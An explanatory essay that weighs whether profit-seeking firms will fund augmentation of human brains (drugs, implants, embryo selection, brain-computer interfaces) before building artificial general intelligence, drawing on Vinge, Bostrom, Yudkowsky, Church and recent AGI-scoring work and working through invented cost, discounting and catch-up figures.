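# Whether economic incentives favour augmenting human brains over building artificial general intelligence

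## What is being compared

A firm that wants more or better thinking can spend its research budget on drugs, implants or genetic methods that make human brains more capable, or on computers that do the thinking themselves. If research on the computers goes far enough, it ends in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do.

Some argue that firms profit by improving what already exists, and that the human brain is the best general intelligence we have, so investment will go to better brains before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. Opponents answer that a firm can own and sell a machine, and can copy and revise it far faster than it can change a person. Others think that each technology makes the other more valuable, so a firm might sensibly pay for both.

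At least one firm has done so. In January 2026 OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI, invested in Merge Labs, a start-up working on brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes such devices as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. Bloomberg put the whole funding round at $252 million and TechCrunch at $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). The press reports also valued the lab at roughly $850 million, but OpenAI disclosed no terms, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*.

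The deal is weak evidence about incentives because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has not said how much of the money was its own. The deal is more useful for showing how easily the options overlap. A device that connects a brain to an AI model could improve the brain, serve as an accessory for the model, or do both.

### Brains, tools and machines

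"Augmenting" people usually covers two things. Biological augmentation means raising a person's cognitive ability by changing the body or brain, through genes, drugs or implants. Software assistance means raising what a person can do with external tools, including AI, without changing the brain. For example, an accountant can get through more work with a spreadsheet than with a ledger. AGI goes further than either, because it could do the accountant's job without the accountant.

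Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished internal from external methods in their 2006 essay *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*. They wrote that the list of biological enhancements was growing, but that the most dramatic gains in people's ability to process information had come from information technology and from better ways of organising people, such as markets and peer review.

The abacus, the search engine and the AI coding assistant all show that customers will pay for tools that make them more effective. Advocates of biological augmentation can easily misuse that history, because they still need separate evidence that customers will pay for a change to the brain, that someone can produce a worthwhile change at a tolerable price, and that regulators would allow its sale to healthy people. The success of software assistants probably favours AGI over biological augmentation, if it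 favours either, because the revenue goes to software companies, some of which are trying to build AGI.

Brain-computer interfaces are hard to classify as either biological enhancement or software assistance. A rough test is whether the person still thinks better than before when the outside computer is switched off. If a stimulating implant improves someone's memory by itself, the gain is biological. If the implant only carries questions to an AI model and answers back, the brain works as it always did, and the device is a surgical way of delivering software assistance. Merge Labs could end up selling either, or something in between.

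*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of AGI definition and finds that whether a system counts as AGI depends on which one is used. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the more exact definitions, which requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, weights them equally, and scores AI systems on tasks adapted from human tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

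Newer models have since overtaken those two. The larger difficulty for an economic question is that, as Hendrycks and colleagues state, their score measures human-level cognition rather than economically valuable know-how and does not directly predict automation. A firm deciding what to fund cares about work it can sell, so a definition in terms of work fits the decision better. But even if AGI means matching humans at most tasks, people can argue over which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* observes.

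### What "cheaper" means

Advocates of brain augmentation and of artificial general intelligence each claim that their approach is cheaper, often without saying which cost they mean. They could mean the cost of reaching a given level of ability for the first time, the cost of each further unit of cognitive work after that, or the amount an investor must spend for each dollar of profit.

Some invented figures show how far apart these can be. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop, and that each extra hour of competent work it makes possible then costs $50 to supply, once someone has made the pills, monitored the patients and paid the workers. Suppose a machine costs $10 billion to develop and $5 an hour to run. For n hours of work the totals are:

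- drug: $1 billion + $50 × n
- machine: $10 billion + $5 × n

The drug costs a tenth as much as the machine to develop but ten times as much to use. The drug is cheaper overall until use reaches 200 million hours, roughly what 100,000 people work in a year, after which the machine is cheaper. So in a large enough market, a lower cost of use can outweigh a big advantage in development cost.

Profit also depends on price. If an hour of this work sells for $60, the machine's owner clears $55 on it. If rivals then build equivalent machines and push the price down to $6, the owner clears $1 and needs to sell 10 billion hours to recover the development cost. The machine may then have been a poor investment, even though it is still the cheapest source of thinking. The drug maker can't compete at $6, but if it holds a patent and sells to people whose work the machine cannot do, it could earn more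 on each dollar invested than the machine's owner, while selling a far more expensive hour.

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that improving people might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from nothing. He was talking about reaching it for the first time, while the point that software is nearly free to copy is about the cost of further units, so both could be right.

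A fair comparison also requires the same level of ability on both sides. A treatment that makes a competent engineer slightly better starts with someone who can already do nearly everything an engineer does. A machine has to acquire all of those abilities first, unless the buyer wants only one part of the engineer's job done, in which case the machine has to match only that part.

### The economic terms

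The claim that firms prefer to improve what exists relies on the distinction innovation researchers draw between incremental and radical innovation. An incremental innovation improves a product or process while keeping its basic design, whereas a radical one replaces it with something built on a different design or body of knowledge. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, use the example of a ceiling fan. A better blade is an incremental innovation, while a move to central air conditioning is radical because it introduces compressors, refrigerants and new technical disciplines.

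Henderson and Clark treat the distinction as a matter of degree and describe cases in between. A portable fan has much the same parts as a ceiling fan, arranged differently. A digital telephone dial can replace an analogue one without changing the rest of the telephone.

Their framework applies to a manufactured product that one organisation designs and somebody buys. This matters here because no firm designs or sells human brains. Whether an innovation counts as incremental depends on what the firm already makes. A pill that slightly improves memory would be a small change to the brain, but developing it might require science that is entirely new to the company. An AI model somewhat better than last year's is an incremental innovation for the company that sold last year's, even if a long enough series of such models would end in something radical.

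An incumbent is a firm that already sells in the market that an innovation would change. Xerox was the incumbent in plain-paper copiers when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable machines in the mid-1970s.

Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the firm that funds it can keep. If a company proved that a common vitamin sharpens memory, appropriability would be low because every other vitamin seller could profit from the finding.

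Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, in this case one more unit of cognitive work. For a printed book, it covers the paper, ink and binding of one more copy, but not the years the author spent writing.

Present value is what a future payment is worth today, after a discount for the wait and the risk. An investor who requires an annual return of r values a payment of X due in t years at X / (1 + r)^t. At 10% a year, $100 due in two years is worth about $83 now, and $100 due in twenty years about $15. This discount greatly reduces the present value of any method that starts with an embryo, because the embryo takes about twenty years to become a working adult.

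### IQ points and their limits

Researchers usually report gains in human cognition in IQ points. Test makers scale IQ scores so that, in a large reference sample, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A treatment that added 5 points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

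That makes IQ a decent way of saying where someone stands among other people, but a point of IQ is not a fixed amount of ability in the way that a centimetre is a fixed length. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people without measuring the distances between them. The step from 65 to 80, for example, probably represents a different amount of ability from the step from 100 to 115. Beaujean and colleagues think this does little harm to correlations across large groups, but much more when someone interprets the gap between particular scores. Any figure in dollars per IQ point deserves the same caution, since the points may not be equal.

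Comparing people with machines is harder still. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) liken giving an AI model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their technical argument concerns measurement invariance, which holds when a test relates to the underlying trait in the same way for two groups. A standard model writes the score on test item i as

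X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, α_i is a baseline for the item, λ_i is how strongly the item responds to the trait, and ε_i is noise. Psychologists estimate α_i and λ_i from human answers. If a machine gets an item right because the answer was in its training data, the human value of λ_i does not apply, and the machine's score can't support the conclusion that a person's would. Sühr and colleagues work through the mathematics with a personality questionnaire, so its application to IQ is an extension, though they make the broader case against reading intelligence off human tests as well.

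A single score summarises people's abilities tolerably well because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to this correlation, and that one common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. He ran a similar analysis on AI models, using standard benchmarks as the tests. On four benchmarks, the leading factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards.

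Much of the correlation between the models' scores may come from their release dates, because early models did badly at everything and later ones do well at everything, which makes all the scores rise together. The numbers therefore may not mean that machines have more general intelligence than people do. The fall to 64% is also based on four models, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. Her claim is compatible with Krakauer's correlations, because a factor that ranks models against one another may not predict which easy task a particular model will fail.

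Intelligence tests designed for people also have practical problems when applied to machines. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that a program built for IQ questions might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) adapted the Wechsler adult intelligence test for AI models but left out the processing-speed subtests, although speed is one of the differences that matter most to a buyer of cognitive work. The researchers saw no clear way to include those subtests and keep the comparison with human norms valid.

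IQ points are a suitable measure for human augmentation because they compare a person with other people. For machines, and for comparing machines with people, a better unit is a specified piece of work done to a specified standard, such as a correct tax return or a lasting fix for a software fault. A buyer can put a price on that work whether a person or a machine did it.

### What firms will fund and what they should fund

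The claim that economic incentives favour one path is a forecast of what profit-seeking firms will do, not a judgment about what they should do. Someone might believe that society would be safer or fairer if brain augmentation came before AGI and still expect investment to go to AGI, or dread the genetic selection of children and still expect it to sell well.

One reason the forecast and the judgement can differ is appropriability, which is a company's ability to profit from the value it creates. The company with the vitamin could do a great deal of good for very little money, but its shareholders would have almost no reason to pay for the trial. A government or a charity might pay instead. Such spending belongs in the forecast to the extent that it changes the costs, risks or rewards that firms face.

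## The case for improving the human brain first

One argument for improving the human brain first is that it can already do most of what a machine would still have to learn.

Vinge made an early version of this argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might bring people and computers so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect itself. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

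Most of the projects he proposed are ordinary computer science. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, graphics tools that divide the work of making art between a person and a computer, decision-support programs that take guidance as well as give it, and office networks that make a group more effective than its individual members. He also included the Internet, whose power he thought people vastly underestimated. These projects all use software to assist people and leave the brain itself unchanged.

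Vinge's proposals became much harder to carry out when they involved the brain itself. He thought a direct link carrying 100 bits a second was feasible and would greatly help stroke patients. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He considered adding a fast connection to the brain's existing paths "vastly more intractable", and his best idea was to let the electrodes and the brain develop together in an embryo, starting with animals. Vinge therefore supports the view that helping people think is easier than replacing them, but he is a poor authority for the claim that changing their brains is also easier.

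He was also writing more about difficulty than profit. When he discussed competition, he argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first. That competition gives firms a reason to build machines even if improving people is easier.

### Doubts about the market for AGI

Some writers reach an economic argument from the other side, by doubting that AGI would pay. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from a time when a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) still made a model large, gives four reasons for doubt:

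- Most companies that use machine learning use simple models, because no competent data scientist picks a sophisticated one where a simple one would do.
- Making a model larger brings diminishing returns.
- Engineers can write tests for a program that does a few tasks, but it is much harder to write tests for one that should do any task.
- People have a comparative advantage in work such as planning, so most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them.

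The first reason hardly matters, since a few companies could build AGI and rent it to the rest. The testing problem is real, but a company could test a general model only on the tasks its customers pay for and release it anyway.

The point about diminishing returns is stronger. Researchers often find that a model's loss, a measure of its errors in training, follows a power law

loss = a × N^(−b)

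where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants. If b were 0.1, each doubling of N would cut the loss by about 7%. A loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.93 and then to 0.87, so each doubling would add more parameters than the one before and achieve slightly less. But loss is not profit. The post itself concedes that the best search engine may earn a hundred times as much as the second best, in which case going from 97% to 98% on some measure of performance could be worth far more than going from 96% to 97%.

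A person can have a comparative advantage even when a machine is better at everything. Suppose a machine can check 1,000 images or write 10 plans in an hour, while a person can check 10 images or write 5 plans. In the time it takes to write one plan, the machine could check 100 images and the person only 2, so it makes sense for the person to do the planning. That reasoning depends on machine time being scarce. If the firm can rent a second machine for $5 an hour, it can get plans for 50 cents each, and an hour of the person's planning is worth no more than $2.50.

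*Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, a LessWrong post, argues that the world's people, about 7.7 billion at the time, already are general intelligences, and that an employer can hire most of them for less than $2 an hour. This limits what anyone would pay for an AGI that did the same work no better. It also makes brain augmentation look like a bad business, because if ordinary thinking is so cheap and plentiful, it isn't obvious who would pay for more of it. The post itself credits the advance of civilisation to better tools, not smarter people. One reader replied that AGI could beat people on speed, cost, quality or organisation, and so need not merely add to the supply of average workers.

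Carboncopies, an organisation interested in emulating brains in software, argues that if computing clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion still haven't produced AGI, further scaling is unlikely to be a cost-effective way to reach it compared with hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which might have to come from studying the human brain. That would be a reason to fund neuroscience, though researchers could use the findings to build better machines.

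Novelist Ramez Naam made a narrower claim in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, that there is a "huge lack of incentive" to build sentient AI, since nobody wants a self-driving car that asks for a raise or refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods. Hertling (2014) wrote a rebuttal, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, which compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. But Naam's point about incentives is compatible with heavy investment in AGI. He expected lots of demand for an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions and deal with other people, provided it had no feelings or wishes of its own. Such a secretary would count as AGI if it became good at enough other jobs.

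These are all reasons to doubt an investment in AGI, but an investor who accepts them might put the money into spreadsheet software or warehouses rather than brain enhancement. The case for brain enhancement also requires evidence that it would be a good investment.

### Brains as a moving target

George Church, a Harvard Medical School geneticist whose inventions underlie several biotechnology companies, comes closest to making this case in the Future of Life Institute interview *On the Future of Computation, Synthetic Biology, and Life with George Church* (2020). He thought natural intelligence was ahead of AI and would stay ahead for quite a while. He described biological intelligence as "a moving target" and said people who expect machines to overtake us assume that machines improve while brains stay the same.

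Church based this on how fast two technologies were advancing. Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to be levelling off. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, was advancing faster, and he counted the enhancement of human intelligence as part of it. He expected AGI to be possible in several physical materials and thought people would end up using whichever was most economic. He thought biology had the economic advantage, mainly because brains use so little energy.

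He also answered the objection that computers are easier to copy than brains. He granted that copying a large data set is cheap today, while educating a child takes decades and doesn't produce an exact copy of the teacher. But DNA can store data about a million times more densely than any comparable non-chemical system, and a copy costs pennies. He saw no reason why people could not have such storage embedded in their brains within a hundred years. Even if he is right, a hundred years is a very long time for an investor to wait. Discounted at 10% a year, $100 due in a hundred years is worth less than one cent today.

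Church's case is weakest on how fast people are improving, for which he gave no figure. He could point to rapid progress in storing data in DNA and to the falling price of genetic counselling, but cheaper biological tools don't by themselves make anyone more intelligent. When the interviewer objected that AI had advanced largely by applying more computation to more data, Church replied that people could use those data too. He then suggested that a hybrid of people and computers would beat either alone, which is different from arguing that the human brain should be improved first.

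A bolder version of the argument, which has circulated online, also predicts that research on superhuman AGI could become economically infeasible. If augmenting people is easier than building AI, each dollar spent on it buys more progress. Smarter people also raise the standard a machine must meet to count as superhuman. Firms would therefore keep funding further improvements to people instead of superhuman AGI.

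### The argument in steps

No single published work seems to set out the whole argument from profit to better brains. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. Firms put their money where they expect the highest return.
2. Returns are usually highest on improvements to things that already exist.
3. The human brain is the best general intelligence that already exists.
4. Improving the brain is therefore the incremental way to get more general intelligence, and building AGI is the radical way.
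5. So firms will invest in better brains before they invest in AGI.

This argument has some merit, because a small improvement to a very large number of existing brains can be worth a lot of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pill makes engineers 2% more productive and that each engineer produces $100,000 of work a year. The pill is then worth $2,000 a year per engineer, or $20 billion a year across 10 million engineers. By contrast, a machine with 2% of an engineer's abilities might be worth nothing.

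Even if firms do earn more from incremental improvements, which is an empirical question, the best existing example of something isn't necessarily the best thing to improve. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for a halt to AI development, compares augmented humans to cyborg horses. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when the Model T appeared. The comparison shows that an excellent existing product can be a bad place to start, though it doesn't prove that brains are like horses. AI companies can also make incremental improvements to their own previous models.

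The conclusion also depends on two premises that the five steps leave out. One is that some firm can sell the improvement for more than it costs to develop and supply. A common vitamin that sharpened memory would not meet this condition, however beneficial it was, because every rival could sell it too.

The other missing premise is that the improvement arrives soon enough to give investors the return they require. For an investor who requires 10% a year, a brain treatment that tripled the money invested in twenty years would be worse than software that returned $1.30 per dollar in two years.

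Waiting is also risky because the price of mental work may fall in the meantime. The pill in the example was worth $2,000 a year because an engineer's work sold for $100,000. If machines cut the price of that work to $10,000 before the pill reaches the market, a 2% improvement will be worth only $200 a year.

Vinge's own examples satisfy both premises much more easily than biology does. A software company can charge for a program and release it within a few years. Vinge noted that one of his projects, letting people use computers without sitting in front of one, was already attracting a lot of effort because it fitted known economic advantages. If firms follow the easiest profitable route to more capable people, they may well stop at software without altering the brain.

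### How fast the target has to move

Church's moving target is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose people start at 100 on some scale of useful ability and machines start at 50. People improve by a fraction h each year and machines by a fraction m, so after t years:

- people: 100 × (1 + h)^t
- machines: 50 × (1 + m)^t

If m is greater than h, machines catch up after

t = ln(100/50) / ln((1 + m)/(1 + h))

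years. If m is equal to h or smaller, they never do. The table gives the number of years until machines catch up, for some invented rates.

| People improve by | Machines improve by 10% a year | Machines improve by 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 2% a year | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| 8% a year | 37.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% a year | never | 2.9 |

If machines improve by 10% a year, augmentation could make a great deal of difference, because people who improved by 8% a year would stay ahead for decades. If machines improve by 40% a year, improving people by 2% a year delays machines catching up by about seven weeks. A larger head start for people would add to the delay but would not change whether machines catch up. If machines started at 25 instead of 50, every wait in the table would double.

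People will stay ahead of machines permanently only if they improve at least as fast. Being first, or being easier to improve at the outset, is not enough. Nobody can measure the two rates on a common scale, for the same reasons that IQ points are a poor unit for machines. But the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues calculated more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no drug, implant or genetic method has changed people nearly as much in two years.

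Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thought the available enhancements would let people keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months, because AI research would keep improving AI while brains stayed much the same. *If Anyone Builds It* adds a doubt about brain-computer interfaces, since screens and eyes already get information into the brain quite well. An implant would have to load knowledge in a form that fits a person's existing thoughts and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how to do that. Shulman still thought augmentation might help people make better early decisions about AGI, and the website recommends augmenting people in the hope that they would find a way out of the danger.

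A defender of the moving target argument could hope that machine progress will slow. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, by analogy with methods for simulating molecules. A machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 41% more intelligent than itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, for a total of one doubling. If the square law is right, this supports Naam's argument against a sudden runaway. It gives little support to the moving target argument, because his machine has already overtaken its makers when the calculation starts. The same law would presumably also slow augmented people who were trying to design their own next improvement.

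Another problem with the claim that smarter people would make AGI research economically infeasible is that machines don't have to overtake people to be worth buying. Suppose an accountant charges $50 an hour and completes one tax return an hour, and a machine can produce an equally good return for $5. A treatment that makes the accountant 50% faster lowers her cost to about $33 a return. She may now be far better than the machine at difficult cases, but she would have to work ten times as fast as she did before the treatment to match its price for an ordinary return.

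## The case for building machines first

People who expect machines to come first can agree that the brain is the best general intelligence in existence and still think it is not the best place to start. That depends on how cheaply someone can modify the brain, which did not evolve to be easy to modify.

Yudkowsky (2008) made this argument in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who has spent most of his career on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and he was comparing ways of reaching intelligence beyond the human range, not ways of making money. He began with an extreme proposal, in which scientists scan a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrade the copy until it is superintelligent. He thought anyone able to do this could already have built an AI:

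- The computer would need far more power than the brain has, because it would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information.
- Scanners good enough for the job would already have given researchers years of detailed pictures of working neural circuits.
- To make the copy smarter, researchers would have to understand how the brain's high-level functions contribute to intelligence.

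He also wrote that the human brain "is not end-user-modifiable." Its parts have adapted to work within narrow limits. A change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can trigger schizophrenia, so an upgrade that makes a person cleverer might also make them insane.

Yudkowsky compared augmenting human brains to enlarging a living bird until it is the size of a Boeing 747. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but he thought it would be easier than enlarging the bird. Engineers who don't understand flight can't get around that by starting with an animal that already flies. By the same reasoning, he thought it would be easier to build artificial general intelligence first and then have it augment human brains.

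The comparison works well against the scanning proposal, which he called a deliberately extreme case, but less well against a pill. He granted that caffeine may make some people smarter, though not substantially smarter than Einstein. He suggested that if a treatment doesn't make anyone smarter than the best existing minds, the effort might be better spent on finding an extremely smart person and putting them to work. That may be good advice for preventing a catastrophe, but it hardly matters to a drug company, because a pill that makes engineers 2% more productive will sell even if none of them becomes smarter than Einstein.

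Yudkowsky was not strongly confident in his conclusion. He said he was not sure that Friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest, was easier or safer than augmentation. There were many conceivable ways to augment a person, and he might switch jobs if one turned out to be easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. But he feared that biology would take too long, because researchers would have to work around poor designs produced by natural selection, regulators might refuse to approve the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their craft.

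An investor's choice between building a machine and enhancing brains depends largely on how fast the cost of enhancement rises with the size of the gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs $10 billion to design, and that a treatment giving customers x% more output costs $10 million × x². A 2% gain then costs $40 million, a 32% gain costs about as much as the machine, and a 100% gain costs $100 billion. If the treatment cost $10 million × x, it would stay cheaper than the machine until the gain reached 1,000%. Yudkowsky's bird analogy implies that the cost rises steeply, but nobody has measured how steeply.

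### Why evolution has not already made the change

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, try to guess which human enhancements might be easy to make by asking why people have not already evolved to have them. If nobody can answer that for a proposed enhancement, they suspect that the apparent improvement has a large hidden drawback. They count something as an enhancement if it improves part of a person beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new ability, so a drug that improves a healthy memory qualifies but one that restores a failing memory doesn't.

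One good answer is that conditions have changed. Food was scarce for most of human evolution, and the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy (60% in newborns) despite being only about 2% of its mass. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Abundant food and caesarean births have since relaxed both limits. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore see no evolutionary objection to a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, slightly prolonged it in infancy, or gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories. They make a similar case for concentration, because a hunter-gatherer had to notice a predator approaching from the side, while an office worker mostly needs to ignore distractions.

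Adjusting an old compromise is the most promising approach for a developer looking for cheap gains. Bostrom and Sandberg compare it to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, which is much easier than designing a car. Their comparison supports improving what exists, at least when the improvement is small.

But a caesarean only makes it safer to deliver a baby with a larger head. Growing a larger or better brain would still require a safe treatment, and Bostrom and Sandberg describe such treatments as hypothetical. The gain might also be modest, since they report a correlation of only about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive capacity. Even if that correlation arose entirely because larger brains improve cognition, a brain one standard deviation larger would add only about 5 IQ points on average (0.33 × 15).

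Better conditions may already have produced some of the gains. IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group. Readers in the group suggested that the causes were better nutrition, smaller families and, in later decades, less exposure to lead. If they are right, brains respond to their surroundings more than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. But no company could have charged people for the IQ points they gained from smaller families or cleaner air.

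Another good answer to the evolutionary question is that people want things natural selection did not favour. Contraception, for example, helps people plan their families but would have been an evolutionary disadvantage. Bostrom and Sandberg note that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. A mutation that made people cleverer but left them with slightly fewer children could therefore die out, while a treatment with the same effects could still sell well. This answer is less helpful when an ability was also useful to our ancestors. General reasoning probably was, so we would still need to explain why an easy way of improving it had not already evolved.

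Evolution may have lacked the necessary tools. Natural selection can only work with changes that genes can produce, but chemists and surgeons can make others. Some of the largest gains may come from new tools of this kind, but investors would have to pay to develop them. Bostrom and Sandberg also urge caution, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what scientists still can't do with advanced technology.

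Some familiar drugs don't immediately pass the test. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil keep people awake, which would be an easy gain if sleep only saved energy. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't understand well, so sleeping less may cause harm that extra food can't fix.

Passing the test removes one reason to expect a treatment to fail, but doesn't show that it works. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the warning that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems that people understand poorly often fail or backfire. Profitable treatments could still pass the test, especially ones that adjust an outdated evolutionary compromise. But each adjustment can only happen once. A drug company that had corrected our tendency to get distracted would need to find a different improvement for its next product, and people trying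 to stay ahead of machines would need new improvements year after year.

### Bostrom's comparison of the paths

In chapter 2 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI with four other routes to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's.

| Path | How far Bostrom thought it could go | What he thought would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Vastly beyond any biological brain | Unsolved theoretical problems, so the timing is hard to predict |
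| Whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain | A digital mind that could do human intellectual work, and possibly much more later | Scanning, image analysis and computing power |
| Biological enhancement | At least weak forms of superintelligence | Children take decades to grow up |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely to produce superintelligence | Surgical risk, and competition from devices outside the body |
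| Better networks and organisations | Possibly a weak, collective superintelligence | Communication costs and bureaucracy |

*SRG 4* summarizes Bostrom's chapter as saying that genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But he allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic data, ten for parents to adopt the method in large numbers, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to become productive. That adds up to 35 to 45 years, so he expected no significant effect on society before the middle of this century. AI has no comparable minimum wait. He also thought machines had far more room to improve, since even the transistors of 2014 were ten million times faster than neurons.

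Bostrom also doubted that brain implants would give healthy people much that screens and eyes don't already provide. The retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits a second, but making sense of the information is slower, and speeding that up would mean upgrading almost the entire brain. An implant that did so would amount to AGI. Since "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone", he saw no need to put it inside a skull.

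One experiment suggested that an implant could improve a healthy brain. Researchers recorded signals in one part of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and sent a clear version of the expected signal to another part. The rats got better than normal at remembering which of two levers was correct. Bostrom wondered whether such an implant would still help people, who can use pen and paper. A company selling implants to healthy people would have to offer enough improvement over a notebook or phone to justify brain surgery.

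Whole brain emulation is perhaps the most literal way to build on the brain we already have. Bostrom was fairly confident it would eventually work, because it depends more on better scanners and computers than on new theories. He still thought AI would probably come first, because researchers could apply partial results from emulation to build AI that used some of the brain's methods.

The If Anyone Builds It website suggests that the same could happen with implants. If scientists began to work out how the brain stores thoughts, their half-finished results might inspire AI researchers before biologists could turn them into a useful implant. A firm investing in better brains could patent a device or a drug, but it would find it much harder to stop an AI company from learning from its published brain research. Some of the money it spent on augmentation would then help its competitors.

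Bostrom ranked the technologies by how far they would get and how soon they would arrive, not by how much they would earn. Embryo selection could be profitable for fertility clinics long before it had any effect on science or the economy. Bostrom also expected cognitively enhanced people to play a growing role if machine intelligence hadn't arrived by mid-century.

### Birds, horses and fires

The If Anyone Builds It website uses the cyborg horse to illustrate timing as well as difficulty. It claims that engineers who began work on the horse two to twenty years before the first mass-market car would still have finished after the car makers.

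A new design can win because it can avoid some of the old one's limits. *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, in Invention and Technology, explains that birds have their wings on top of their bodies because muscles work by contracting, so the muscles that pull the wing down have to sit below it. An aircraft doesn't have those muscles, so its designer can put the wings lower. Computers similarly avoid some of the brain's limits. A baby's brain must be small enough to pass through the birth canal, but a data centre has no such limit, and its owner can buy more electricity if it needs more energy.

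But examples of an old design losing are easy to find in hindsight. Bostrom pointed out that although the first successful aeroplanes did not flap their wings, people first mastered fire by copying the fires they found in nature. He thought it was still unclear which of these machine intelligence would resemble. AI researchers had already borrowed from biology, since brains inspired neural networks and theories of animal learning helped motivate reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards.

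Aircraft designers have also gone back to birds for ideas. In USC Viterbi's *A Lesson in Flight from the Experts*, aerospace engineer Geoff Spedding says there are independent reasons to think bird shapes may be efficient. He says the choice of bird to imitate depends on the mission and on how sophisticated the materials and controls are. An old design that is poor for one job can therefore be worth reconsidering for another, or when better materials become available.

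The bird analogy also supports AGI less than it first seems to. A 747 carries passengers better than any bird could, but it can't find its own food, land on a branch or reproduce. Airlines don't need those abilities, because they only sell transport. Companies might likewise make a great deal of money from machines that prepare tax returns or write software better than people do, and never find it worthwhile to build one that does nearly everything.

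The examples of the horse and the bird show only that an old design can lose. To conclude that brains will lose, one would need evidence about brains, such as how quickly the cost of improving them rises and how soon the improvements would reach the market.

### Whether full automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that competition will lead someone to build machines that replace human workers, whatever anyone prefers. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare two ways of getting rooms cleaned. One is to give a cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, but every room still needs a person in it. The other is to build a robot that cleans by itself, after which a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the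 same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so full automation will be worth more than tools.

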